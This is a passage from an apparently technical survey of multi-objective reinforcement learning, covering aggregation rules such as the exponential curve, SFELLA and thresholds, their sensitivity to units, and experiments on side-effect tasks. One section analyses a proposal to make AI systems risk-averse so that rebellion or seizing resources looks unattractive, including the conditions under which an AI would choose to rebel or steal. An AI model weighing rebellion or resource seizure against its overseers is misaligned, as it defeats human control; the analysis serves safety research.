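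The bound is too loose to be useful when values vary widely. With 1 added to each value, the values of the robot's three plans range from 1 to 11, so κ is 11, and the bound allows the same change in p to multiply the best score by up to 14. The actual change would be far smaller. The bound is also of little use for a large jump, such as the one from a logarithm to the minimum.

The most direct experiment was in language-model training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) split the judgement of a response into about a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity and empathy. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on each principle, and Williams trained a separate preference model on each set of comparisons. He then combined the models' scores in seven ways: a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft-min, an average with a penalty for disagreement, a lower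 quantile, the median, and the geometric mean.

Williams tested how well every rule except the disagreement penalty predicted human preferences. All of them beat a single preference model trained on general principles, but none was clearly better than the others. To see whether training would bring out differences, Williams used each rule to train GPT-2-medium, a small language model, and asked GPT-4-Turbo to choose between the results. The differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise. Williams notes that Bakker and colleagues reported a similar result in 2022 with a very different set-up.

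The experiment suggests that keeping the principles separate helped more than any particular way of combining them. It is weaker evidence about the exponential and logarithmic curves, which Williams did not test in the forms used by MORE or SFELLA. The study's soft-min is a weighted average that can fall when one score improves, so it breaks Williams's condition that, under every rule, the total must never reverse direction as one score increases.

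The test may also have included few pairs of responses that the rules would rank differently. When one response is better on every principle, every rule that rewards improvement ranks it higher, and Williams found fairly strong correlations between some of the principles. A more demanding test would use pairs in which one response is outstanding on one principle and poor on another, while the other response is acceptable on both.

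## Whether the curve applies to steps, outcomes or averages

After choosing a curve, a designer still has to decide what to apply it to. Two robots with the same exponential curve and rewards can make opposite choices if one applies the curve to each run's outcome and the other to the average over many runs.

Write G₁, G₂, … for the total discounted reward on each objective in a single run. These totals vary with chance, and their averages are the values V₁, V₂, …. For an aggregation rule u, the two main criteria are

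Scalarised expected return (SER): u(E[G₁], E[G₂], …)

Expected scalarised return (ESR): E[u(G₁, G₂, …)]

SER averages the outcomes and then applies the curve, while ESR applies the curve to each outcome and then averages the scores. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A company that edits many videos every day cares about its average power use and average delay, which suits SER. A patient goes through a treatment once and cares about how good that one outcome is likely to be, which suits ESR.

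### A coin toss between extremes

Suppose the robot can have (4, 4) for certain, or toss a fair coin that gives (0, 10) or (10, 0). The coin's average is (5, 5). At β = 1, the exponential rule gives these scores:

| Criterion | Coin | Sure (4, 4) | Robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SER (average, then curve) | −0.013 | −0.037 | Coin |
| ESR (curve, then average) | −1.000 | −0.037 | Sure (4, 4) |

Either side of the coin leaves one objective at zero, which under ESR lowers the score by a full point, so the robot would take even a sure (0.7, 0.7) over the coin. Under SER, it would choose the coin over any sure result below (5, 5).

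The order makes no difference to a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. With weights of 1, the coin scores 10 either way. For a rule with diminishing returns, the ESR score never exceeds the SER score. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) note in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* that a plan can be optimal under SER and still score zero under ESR, if each run does well on one objective or the other but never on both.

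If the objectives stand for two people and only one can have the good, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them. SER can express this, because the coin toss has an average return of (5, 5), which scores higher than (0, 10). ESR can't, because it averages the scores of the two outcomes, and that average is never higher than the better score. The case for ESR is stronger when both objectives serve one owner, since fairness between people is no longer a concern and a good average does little to help an owner who finds the battery flat every other evening.

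In principle, SER can reproduce any ranking of policies that ESR produces, as Röpke (2026) notes in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, but it may need a different function and many more objectives. The general result, from *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* by Subramani, Williams and colleagues, relies on a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. With 100 states and 4 actions, that makes 40,000 rewards.

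### Taking turns

The designer can also apply the curve to the rewards at every step and add up the results. Suppose the robot acts twice and can choose (0, 10), (10, 0) or (4, 4) each time. Without discounting, the scores at β = 1 are:

| Plan | Totals | Curve on totals | Curve on each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10), then (10, 0) | (10, 10) | −0.00009 | −2.0001 |
| (4, 4) twice | (8, 8) | −0.00067 | −0.0733 |
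| (0, 10) twice | (0, 20) | −1.00000 | −2.0001 |

Scoring the totals favours taking turns, while scoring each step heavily favours (4, 4). Step-by-step scoring also gives the same score to a robot that alternates and to one that neglects the first objective completely, because it scores each step separately and so the second step can't make up for the first.

This choice matters in the feeding task that Smith and colleagues used to compare MORE with SFELLA, where an agent has to alternate between food and drink. A single step changes each reward by at most 0.1, and both curves are almost straight over that range. Applying the exponential curve (plus 1) to single steps gives the food tile a score of about 0.0010 and the drink tile about 0.0016, so the agent would stay on the drink tile and lose 90 units of food over 5,000 steps.

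Step-by-step scoring is right when harm happens immediately and later steps can't undo it. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises disproportionately with the force of an impact, and many gentle bumps are less dangerous than one violent crash.

Some problems need more than one of these criteria. Mertens and colleagues describe a firm that assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances for 30 days. Ignoring random variation, the most skilled worker would absorb a dose of 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, and the other two would absorb 28 and 56. The curve for daily exposure drops most steeply around a dose of 25, so it favours giving the task to the most skilled worker every day. That worker would then absorb 525 over the month, but the monthly curve drops most steeply around 400. Sharing the task lowers that worker's total,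 but anyone else who does it absorbs more than 25 that day. Mertens and colleagues report that the three criteria led to different schedules, and that considering all three at once led to yet another. They know of no method that optimises for several timescales together.

### In what sense MORE and SFELLA are risk averse

MORE and SFELLA agents apply their curves to Q-values, which are already averages over random outcomes. The curves therefore protect against a low average on any objective, but not against a reward that varies widely around a good average.

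Plan B cleans 6 rooms and leaves a battery reserve of 3. A new plan also cleans 6 rooms but leaves a reserve of 0 or 6.2 with equal probability, for an average of 3.1. The exponential rule, applied to the averages, gives the new plan −0.048 and B −0.052, so the robot picks the new plan even though it drains the battery half the time. If the robot scored each outcome separately and then averaged the scores, the new plan would get −0.50 and the robot would choose B.

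In the paper that tested SFELLA, Smith and colleagues call soft maximin "risk averse" in the title and describe the incentives of both rules as "conservative, loss-averse" in the abstract. This is accurate if the risk is that some objective does badly on average. In economics, however, a risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and neither rule ranks the sure amount higher when applied to averages. With only one objective, the curve would not change which plan is chosen, because the plan with the highest average also has the highest curved average.

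### Diminishing returns applied to gambles

A recent safety proposal depends on applying the curve to outcomes. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to treat resources such as money and computing power as having diminishing returns. The suggested curve for wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

This is the same exponential curve, with α in place of β, but it applies to a single quantity, wealth, in each possible outcome. At α = 0.01 (with w in dollars), a sure $40 scores 0.330 and an even chance of $100 or nothing scores 0.316, so the AI takes the $40. An AI that applied the curve to average wealth would take the gamble, which averages $50.

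The purpose is to make rebellion unattractive to an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. Suppose such an AI sees a 50% chance of seizing almost unlimited resources and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. Even unlimited wealth scores at most 1, so rebellion is worth 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating, it cooperates when

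0.51·[1 − exp(−0.01x)] > 0.5

which takes about $394. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would hold out for about 98% of what a successful rebellion would bring, since 0.5/0.51 is about 0.98. So would an AI that applied the curve to its average wealth, because half of an enormous sum is still an enormous average.

Setting α too high is also dangerous. At α = 0.1, the AI would choose a 99% chance of stealing $10, with an expected utility of 0.63, over a 51% chance of the $394, with an expected utility of 0.51. Forethought also accepts that the scheme fails if the AI is more confident that a rebellion would succeed than that it would be paid. The case is theoretical so far. Forethought sketches ways to train this attitude and suggests that companies start by measuring how risk-averse their systems already are.

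One reason to choose the exponential is that an AI's attitude to a given gamble then doesn't change as it accumulates reward. This also simplifies what an agent with several objectives has to remember.

### Why the agent has to remember past rewards

Peng and colleagues describe a robot taxi in neighbourhood A with three time slots left before it must recharge. A ride within A or within B takes one slot and earns 1 on that neighbourhood's objective. Driving from A to B also takes one slot but earns nothing. The best available totals for (A, B) are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), which score −1.05, −0.74 and −1.14 under the exponential rule at β = 1. The taxi should therefore give one ride in A, drive to B and give one ride there.

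After the first ride, the taxi is still in A and has two slots left. If it counts only future rewards, two more rides in A bring (2, 0) and score −1.14, while driving to B brings (0, 1) and scores −1.37, so it stays in A and finishes with (3, 0). To compare the final totals, (3, 0) and (1, 1), it must also count the ride it has already given.

Ordinary Q-learning chooses actions based only on future rewards. It relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a position is the next reward plus the discounted value of the following position. This works for sums because past rewards add the same amount to every option, so they never affect the choice. With a curved rule, past rewards change how much each future reward is worth.

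The usual fix is to add the past to the state, so that the taxi's state consists of its location, its totals so far and the time left. The designer can then reward each step by how much it raises the score of the running totals. Starting from (0, 0), which scores −2, the first ride in A earns 0.63. A ride in B then earns another 0.63, while a second and third ride in A would earn 0.23 and 0.09. These rewards add up to the change in the final score, so a standard algorithm that maximises their sum sends the taxi to B.

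The exponential rule needs less memory than most, because

exp(−(past + future)) = exp(−past)·exp(−future)

Past reward multiplies an objective's term by a fixed factor, as a negative constant does in C-MORE. Only the ratio between these factors affects the choice, so without discounting, an agent with two objectives needs to remember only how far one total is ahead of the other. With a single objective, the factor is the same for every option, so past reward doesn't affect the choice. This is why Forethought's AI takes the same risks at any level of wealth.

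### What a single reward cannot express

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that designing the reward differently generally can't make this memory unnecessary. They consider rewards that are single numbers and depend only on the current state and action, and they ask when such a reward ranks all policies in the same order as a rule for several objectives.

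Their first theorem concerns rules that apply to averages. If any single reward reproduces such a rule's ranking, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. No weighted sum reproduces the rankings of maximin, lexicographic priority or thresholds, except in special cases such as a problem in which the same objective always has the lowest value, so no single reward can reproduce them either. The same is true of the exponential rule wherever its curved contours affect the ranking.

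The second theorem concerns outcomes and holds for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their totals differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. One reward's totals therefore cannot be an exponential or logarithmic function of another's.

Skalse and Abate point out an exception for tree-shaped environments, where the agent never returns to an earlier state. Only one path leads to each state, so the state alone determines what happened before it. In other environments, the designer can get the same advantage by adding past rewards to the state.

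Requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly is demanding. If a designer only wants one policy to come out best, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a suitable reward always exists, but the designer would have to know the policy already to construct it. Skalse and Abate also argue that the full ranking matters in practice, because training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect ones correctly.

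### An algorithm with a guarantee

Peng and colleagues developed an algorithm for ESR called reward-aware value iteration. It works backwards from the end of the task. With no time left, the value of a position is the score of the totals R collected so far. With t steps left and no discounting, it is

V(s, R, t) = max over a of Σ Pr(s′ | s, a)·V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1)

where Pr(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′. The totals could take far too many different values to list, so the algorithm rounds each one down to a multiple of a small number α.

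They prove that, for any smooth rule and any margin of error, a small enough α gives a policy whose expected score is within that margin of the best possible. One rule they work through is the sum of ln(G + 1) over the objectives, which is SFELLA's curve for positive totals. The proof assumes that rewards are deterministic and never negative, but the agent's movements may be random.

The number of combinations of totals grows as (T/α)ᵈ for T steps and d objectives. With 100 steps and α = 1, this is 10,000 for two objectives and 10 billion for five. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities as input. An extended version learns them by exploring and has a similar guarantee, but the computation it requires still grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

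Peng and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated taxi task with up to five queues of passengers, where it beat four other methods in most settings. With five queues, its geometric mean was 2.31, against 1.18 for the best alternative. The weighted sum scored zero because it left at least one queue with nothing. But with two queues and the minimum as the aggregation rule, the algorithm scored 3.0, while a simple method that switched between single-queue policies at fixed intervals scored 4.07. The tests used coarser rounding than the algorithm's guarantee requires, so it doesn't cover these results.

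### Plans that change after the coin lands

Memory alone doesn't solve the problem for SER. Suppose the robot again chooses between a sure (4, 4) and the coin, but can now exchange the coin's result for (1, 1) after the toss. At β = 1, (1, 1) scores −0.74 and either side of the coin scores −1.00, so the robot always exchanges. Its Q-values for tossing therefore become (1, 1), and it learns to take the sure (4, 4). The best plan under SER is to toss the coin and keep the result, which averages (5, 5), but the robot misses it because either result scores worse than (1, 1) once the coin has landed.

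This conflict doesn't arise under ESR, because exchanging is better than keeping after either result, and (4, 4) is better than both. The robot's choices at each stage therefore match the plan that was best at the start. MORE and SFELLA agents apply their curves to Q-values at every decision, so they can fall short of the best average-based plan while still ignoring the variation that ESR would count.

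### Rewards after training

An ordinary agent no longer needs rewards once it has finished learning. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent whose state includes past rewards still needs new ones to keep its totals up to date. These are easy to provide in a video game, but harder to provide for a home robot if its training rewards came from thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment that the home won't have.

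In one example, the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the agent then chooses one of the same two rewards for the second step. The score is the lower of the two objectives' totals. An agent that sees the first reward can always choose the other one and score 4, while an agent that doesn't see it chooses correctly half the time and averages 2.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards, but here it would predict the average, (2, 2), which doesn't help the agent choose. If another first action always led to (3, 3), only the agent without sensors should take it. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise designers who expect to lose the reward signal to use the predicted rewards during training as well, so that the agent learns a policy suited to what it will be able to observe.

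## How units and zero points change the result

Under maximin, the battery is the worst objective in plan B because its reserve is 3 and 6 rooms are clean. This comparison depends on how much charge counts as one unit. If the designer halves the unit, the same reserve counts as 6 and the two objectives tie.

Halving the unit of charge doubles every battery value. Giving two points per clean room instead of one doubles every cleaning value. Neither change affects what the robot's plans do, but either can affect which plan it picks:

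| Rule | Original numbers | Battery values doubled | Cleaning values doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | A | B | A |
| Maximin | C | B | C |
| Exponential, β = 1 | B | B | C |
| SFELLA | B | B | B |

The exponential rule's reversal is the oddest, because doubling the points for cleaning makes the robot switch from B to C, which cleans fewer rooms. B's penalty stays near 0.050, since almost all of it comes from the battery. C's penalty falls from 0.082 to 0.042, because its 3.2 clean rooms now count as 6.4 and the rule no longer treats them as a shortfall.

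Under a weighted sum, larger numbers always make an objective count for more. Under the exponential rule, they also make it look better satisfied. Multiplying an objective's values by a changes the pull of a small real gain on it by a factor of

a·exp(−β(a − 1)V)

where V is the original value. With a = 2 and β = 1, this factor is above 1 only if V is below about 0.69. Doubling the numbers therefore gives a neglected objective more influence and a well-satisfied one less.

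With SFELLA, the robot picks B in all three columns, but a change of units can alter this choice too. If the unit of charge were ten times as large, B's reserve would be 0.3 and the robot would pick A.

### What each rule ignores

A designer can move an objective's zero point by adding a number b to its values, or change its unit by multiplying them by a positive number a. The effect depends on the rule and on whether the change applies to all objectives or only one:

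| Rule | Add b to all | Add b to one | Multiply all by a | Multiply one by a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No effect | No effect | No effect | Multiplies its weight by a |
| Maximin | No effect | Can change the choice | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Exponential | No effect | Multiplies its weight by exp(−βb) | Changes β to aβ | Gives it a separate sharpness, aβ |
| Sum of logarithms | Can change the choice | Can change the choice | No effect | No effect |
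| SFELLA | Can change the choice | Can change the choice | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Fixed threshold | Can change the choice | Matters only for the protected objective | Can change the choice | Matters only for the protected objective |

Under the exponential rule, only the gaps between values matter, and shifting one objective's values works like a C-MORE constant. Multiplying all values by 4 has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 4, which makes the robot switch from B to C. Multiplying only one objective's values changes the sharpness for that objective alone, and no weight can undo that change at every value.

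Maximin tolerates more than the table shows. If all values pass through the same increasing function, the lowest stays lowest, so the ranking survives.

Logarithms cancel units because ln(aV) = ln a + ln V, which adds the same constant to every option's score. But they need a meaningful zero, and they are undefined at zero and below. SFELLA avoids that problem by adding 1 to positive values, at the price of the invariance:

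ln(aV + 1) = ln a + ln(V + 1/a)

Changing the unit so that every value is multiplied by a has the same effect as changing the constant added inside SFELLA's logarithm from 1 to 1/a. SFELLA behaves like a sum of logarithms when the numbers are large and like a plain sum when they are very small. For values below zero, a acts as a sharpness parameter. The zero point also matters, because adding more than 17 to both values of every plan makes SFELLA choose A over B.

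These results concern shifts in values, and shifting rewards doesn't always shift every plan's value by the same amount. In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every plan. But if some plans end the task sooner than others, slower plans receive the extra reward more times. Adding 1 per step would then cancel a delay penalty of 1 per step, and even a weighted sum could rank the plans differently.

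### Comparing people and comparing objectives

Economists face the same problem with rules for combining the well-being of different people. Some conditions on these rules require the verdict to stay the same when certain information changes, and Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes that information as "inadmissible". The results carry over if objectives replace people.

Suppose first that the objectives aren't comparable, so each can be shifted and rescaled separately without changing how the rule ranks the options. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) presents a version of a theorem by Kenneth Arrow, which Sen extended to this case. Under this theorem, a continuous rule that prefers any option that is better on every objective must let a single objective decide everything. A designer who declines to compare charge with cleanliness therefore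 doesn't get a neutral rule. Strict lexicographic priority avoids this result only by giving up continuity, and its lower-ranked objectives still only break ties.

*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) explains how the comparisons we can make limit the rules we can use. If only differences are comparable, such as a gain in charge against a loss in cleaning, the available rules are weighted sums. If only levels are comparable, treating everyone alike and having a mild concern for the worse-off lead to maximin.

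The exponential rule appears in this literature about half a century before MORE. Blackorby and Bossert call it the Kolm–Pollak ordering, after work by the economists Kolm in 1969 and Pollak in 1971. They give a theorem for three or more people that requires a rule to

- treat everyone alike,
- count any gain that harms nobody as an improvement,
- be continuous,
- ignore people whose well-being is the same in both options, and
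- give the same ranking when everyone's well-being shifts by the same amount.

Only the plain sum and the exponential rule meet all five requirements. If the fifth instead requires the ranking to stay the same under a common change of unit, rather than a common shift of the zero point, the rules that qualify are sums of powers. These include the sum of square roots and may weight negative values differently. If the ranking has to stay the same under both kinds of change, only the plain sum qualifies. A designer who accepts the first four requirements and wants a curved rule must therefore give a meaning to the common unit, the common zero point, or both.

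The sum of logarithms does not appear in these results because they cover negative values. It does appear in a related problem, merging conflicting views about how people's well-being compares. *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Roberts, 1996) finds that if those views contain meaningful ratios, the merging rule has a Cobb–Douglas form, a product of powers that ranks options the same way as a weighted sum of logarithms.

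An example from Roberts's 2006 essay shows what a meaningful unit makes possible. Suppose a rule ignores the common unit and zero point, and rates (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. It must then also rate (9, 12) and (6, 18) as equal to (10, 10), because these only halve or double the distances from 10. Such a rule can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. With β at about 0.24, the exponential rule also rates (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good, but it ranks (9, 12) above (10, 10) and (6, 18) below it, so its aversion does grow with inequality.

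Designers rarely know the right units exactly, but they usually have some idea of them. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) studies the cases between full comparability and no comparability. In Sen's example, which Roberts repeats, we can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we don't know how to compare every gain and loss. One approach is to rank two options only when every plausible choice of units ranks them the same way.

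Suppose a unit of charge is worth between half a room and two rooms. A weighted sum ranks C last throughout that range, but the top option switches from A to B at about 1.3 rooms per unit. The owner only has to decide whether the true rate is above or below that point.

### Multiplying the rewards by 0.01 to 100

Smith and colleagues tested how badly chosen units affect SFELLA and a threshold rule. They used four small tasks, two with bottles, one with a box and one with doors. Each had a primary reward for completing the task and an alignment reward that penalised side effects. They ran every task with its original rewards, then with one of the two rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, and repeated each setting 100 times.

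The agents never saw the score that measured their performance over 5,000 learning episodes. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) call the score's weighting arbitrary in an earlier account, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*. In the score, one unit of alignment counts for 10 to 50 units of the primary objective, depending on the task.

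In the task with breakable bottles, where SFELLA scored 6.54 and the threshold rule 1.81 before rescaling, the results were:

| Factor | Primary rescaled: SFELLA | Primary rescaled: threshold | Alignment rescaled: SFELLA | Alignment rescaled: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.51 | 1.96 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 6.43 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 1.77 | 4.44 | −0.22 |
| 100 | 6.40 | 1.81 | −3.49 | −0.48 |

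SFELLA's performance hardly changed as the primary reward grew. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the logarithm, which is consistent with the algebra. For large positive values, multiplying the primary reward by 100 adds about 4.6 to every option's score, which barely affects the ranking. The threshold rule was at least as stable because it only compares primary values with one another. Its scores were lower, but within each of the four tasks they varied by less than 0.3 as the primary reward changed.

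Alignment values are usually at or below zero, where SFELLA is exponential. A value of −0.1 normally gives a penalty of about 0.1. Multiplying that value by 100 makes it −10 and raises the penalty to about 22,000. An agent that sees even a small risk of dropping a bottle may then avoid the actions it needs to finish the job, which probably explains the score of −3.49. The damage was temporary, and SFELLA and the threshold rule both reached 36 after learning. Shrinking the alignment reward had a more lasting effect. With a factor of 0.01, SFELLA scored 7.0 after learning and the threshold rule scored 17.3. With a factor of 0.1, they scored 16.0 and 27.6.

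With a weighted sum, dividing the primary reward by 100 should have the same effect as multiplying the alignment reward by 100, and the scores were close, at 6.01 and 6.05. SFELLA scored 5.51 and −3.49 in the same two settings because it also responds to the overall size of the rewards. The weighted sum scored best of the three rules when the alignment reward was multiplied by 100. Its original one-to-one weighting had given alignment far less weight than the score does.

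Across the four tasks, SFELLA did significantly better than the threshold rule in ten of the 16 settings with a rescaled primary reward and significantly worse in five. Three of those five were in the box task. When the primary reward there was 10 or 100 times as large, SFELLA scored about −11 and the threshold rule scored nearly 11, but SFELLA had done almost as badly with the original rewards. With a rescaled alignment reward, according to the published table, SFELLA did significantly better in six settings and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other eight.

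Smith and colleagues predicted in Hypothesis 3 that a continuous curve would handle changes of scale better than a threshold, especially changes in the scale of alignment. They report "relative robustness improvements against changes in objective scale" in the abstract, and claim in the conclusion that SFELLA responds better to rescaling of either objective. Yet they call support for the hypothesis "mixed" in the results and describe the finding as "contrary to Hypothesis 3" in the discussion. They omit only this one of the six hypotheses from their closing review. They also write that SFELLA never did worse in the breakable-bottle task, although its score of −3.49 is significantly below the comparison score of −0.48.

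The evidence shows only that SFELLA tolerates a primary reward that is too large, at least where it already performs well. It doesn't tolerate an alignment reward that is much too large, a mistake a cautious designer could easily make. In the earlier account, SFELLA also lost its advantage in the breakable-bottle task when the agents applied the curve to single rewards instead of Q-values.

### Putting objectives on a common scale

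Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA for standardised values, which mostly lie between −3 and 3, but the values in their tasks varied much more widely. Standardising subtracts an objective's average from each of its values and divides by the standard deviation, so the result no longer depends on the original unit.

Subtracting the average also moves each objective's zero point separately. Under the exponential rule, this shift acts as a weight on the objective, and under SFELLA it can turn a gain into a loss. Standardizing gains of 2, 4 and 6 gives about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so SFELLA would treat the smallest gain as a loss. Smith and colleagues therefore propose, but have not tested, dividing by the "zero-deviation", the average distance from zero. The same gains then become 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so all three still count as gains.

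Zero-deviation scaling could make the penalties for rare harms extremely large. Suppose an objective is −1 when a vase breaks and 0 otherwise, and one run in 1,000 breaks a vase. The average distance from zero is 0.001, and dividing by that turns the −1 for a broken vase into −1,000. SFELLA's penalty would then be about exp(1000), which is large enough to cause an overflow.

Any scale based on observed values also depends on which values the designer includes. If the robot standardises the values of A, B and C and adds them, the totals are −0.12, 0.49 and −0.37, so it picks B. Adding another plan with values (−3, 6), which B dominates, widens the spread of battery values. Each unit of charge then counts for less, and A wins with 1.21 against 0.74 for B. The choice between A and B therefore depends on a plan that nobody would choose. Roberts points out the same feature in the Borda voting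 rule, which gives each option points according to its rank and so uses other options to estimate how much better one is than another.

A fixed reference event avoids both problems. Smith and colleagues mention earlier work that scaled penalties by "the penalty of some mild action". A designer could set one broken vase to −1 and decide how much lost charge would be equally bad. This comparison is a judgement, but the scale stays the same as the agent improves or new plans appear.

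Language-model developers usually rely on observed values. GDPO (Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from each response's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the average for responses to the same prompt. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) describes GDPO as normalising the advantages for each reward separately and then adding them.

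A result by Lu and Jiang shows why the order matters. For a small enough training step, an objective improves if its reward has a positive covariance with the total score, meaning that responses with higher totals also tend to do better on that objective. For a weighted sum with weights λ₁, λ₂, …, this covariance is

Cov(rₘ, s) = λ₁Cov(rₘ, r₁) + λ₂Cov(rₘ, r₂) + …

Suppose two rewards have equal weights, a variance of 1 each and a covariance of −0.5. The first reward's covariance with the total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so training improves the first objective. If the second reward is tripled, this covariance becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and training makes the first objective worse. Normalising the total afterwards can't change that sign, whereas normalising each reward first restores the covariance to 0.5.

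Normalising each objective separately removes the effect of its original units but gives rare results more influence. If half the responses to a prompt pass a test, the standard deviation is 0.5, and passing is worth 2 more than failing after normalisation. If only one response in 16 passes, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and passing is worth about 4.1 more. The harder test therefore counts about twice as much, whether or not the developer considers it more important.

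## Smooth curves against thresholds during learning

A threshold rule protects an objective outright, but it limits what an agent can learn from its results. Suppose the household robot must secure a battery reserve of 3 before cleaning counts. Below that line, a difference in charge decides between two plans, however many rooms each one cleans. Above it, extra charge makes no difference, because the rule replaces each estimated value Q with

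min(Q, t)

where t is the threshold. (The formula is from *gTLO* (2022), a version of the rule for deep neural networks.) Reserves of 3 and 30 both become 3.

A smooth curve gives some signal everywhere. Under SFELLA, extra charge raises the score at a rate of 0.26 per unit when the reserve is 2.9 and 0.24 when it is 3.1. Another clean room also raises the score in both cases.

The difference matters most early in training, when estimates are poor. If a plan would leave a reserve of 3.05 but the robot estimates 2.95, the threshold rule rejects it in favour of any plan whose estimate reaches the threshold. Under SFELLA, the same error lowers the plan's score by only 0.025. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* first reported that noisy estimates can disrupt non-linear ways of choosing actions. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025)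 also stress this problem in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*. The problem could affect smooth curves too, since they are also non-linear.

Smith and colleagues predicted that a curve would score better than a threshold while the agent was still learning, and that breaking the curve into steps would remove the advantage.

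### Four small tasks

The test used the four tasks from the rescaling experiment, which are set on small grids of tiles. The agent receives a primary reward, which is −1 per step plus 50 in total for finishing, and an alignment reward for avoiding side effects. The hidden performance score is the primary reward minus a penalty for any damage left at the end.

| Task | What the agent must do | What lowers alignment | Hidden penalty |
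|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | Deliver two bottles along a five-tile corridor | A bottle on the ground | 50 per bottle |
| Unbreakable bottles | The same, but it can pick up dropped bottles | A bottle on the ground | 50 per bottle |
| Doors | Reach a goal through doors or by a longer corridor | An open door | 10 per open door |
| Box-pushing | Move a box that blocks the way to a goal | Moving the box from its starting place | 25 per wall touching the box |

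Each task offers a shortcut. In the bottle tasks, an agent can carry both bottles at once, but on each of the three middle tiles it then has a 10% chance of dropping one. Carrying one at a time takes 14 steps and scores 50 − 14 = 36. Carrying both takes 6 steps if nothing falls. If the bottles are breakable, one falls on 27% of trips, which loses 50 points and adds 9 steps, so the average score is about 28. If they are unbreakable, a drop adds only the step needed to pick the bottle up, so carrying both is better and scores about 43.7 on average.

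In the doors task, the agent can walk straight through and leave the doors open (6 moves), close them behind it (8 moves) or go around them (10 moves). In the box task, it can push the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently, or push it sideways, which takes longer but is reversible.

Each broken bottle lowers the visible alignment reward by 1 but the hidden score by 50. Carrying both breakable bottles gains about 5.6 on the primary objective and loses 0.27 on alignment, so it increases the equally weighted sum of the two.

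### Scores during and after learning

After the 5,000 learning episodes, each agent ran for another 100 with learning switched off, and the scores below are averages over 100 repetitions. The agents' choices were close to random at first and became less so as training went on, which is why the averages during learning are far below the final scores:

| Task | Stage | SFELLA | Exponential | Weighted sum | Threshold |
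|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | During | 6.54 | 4.08 | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| | After | 36.00 | Not reported | 27.42 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | During | 27.99 | 16.35 | 28.76 | 27.09 |
| | After | 43.64 | Not reported | 43.70 | 43.63 |
| Doors | During | 4.38 | −9.33 | −0.47 | 3.87 |
| | After | 43.00 | Not reported | 25.00 | 43.00 |
| Box-pushing | During | −10.29 | 5.28 | −14.97 | 10.76 |
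| | After | 4.36 | Not reported | −4.00 | 40.00 |

SFELLA did significantly better than the threshold rule during learning on three of the four tasks, but of those three, only breakable bottles showed a large difference. Its advantages on the three tasks add up to about 6 points, while it scored 21 points lower on the fourth, the box task.

According to the paper's abstract, SFELLA "achieved the same optimal performance after learning". This is true of three tasks but not of the box task, where pushing the box into the corner scores −4 and the safe route scores 40. SFELLA averaged 4.36 on that task, which is exactly what 19 safe runs and 81 corner runs would produce.

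The curve may not be the problem. The corner route has a primary value of 46 and an alignment value of −1, for a SFELLA score of about 2.13. The safe route scores about 3.71 if it ends with the box back in its starting place, with values of 40 and 0, so an agent with accurate estimates would then choose it. Most agents may have settled on the quick route before learning that they could put the box back. Smith and colleagues suggest that this task may require getting alignment right first, as the threshold rule does. SFELLA also reached 40 when the alignment reward was ten times as large.

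The box result also changed between versions of the work. In the 2021 workshop paper, Smith and colleagues reported 11.06 for SFELLA and 10.91 for the threshold rule during learning, and concluded that SFELLA did not clearly underperform on any task. The later paper doesn't explain the reversal. The small advantage in the doors task also reversed, from 4.31 against 4.51 to 4.38 against 3.87. Only the two bottle tasks favoured SFELLA both times.

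The exponential rule scored lowest of the four during learning in the doors and unbreakable-bottle tasks, but beat SFELLA in the box task. Its flat curve could explain both results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 1 − exp(−V) is exactly 1 for any V above about 37, so primary values of 38 and 43 get the same score and the agent has no incentive to finish sooner. In the box task, this helps because it removes the incentive to take the quick route.

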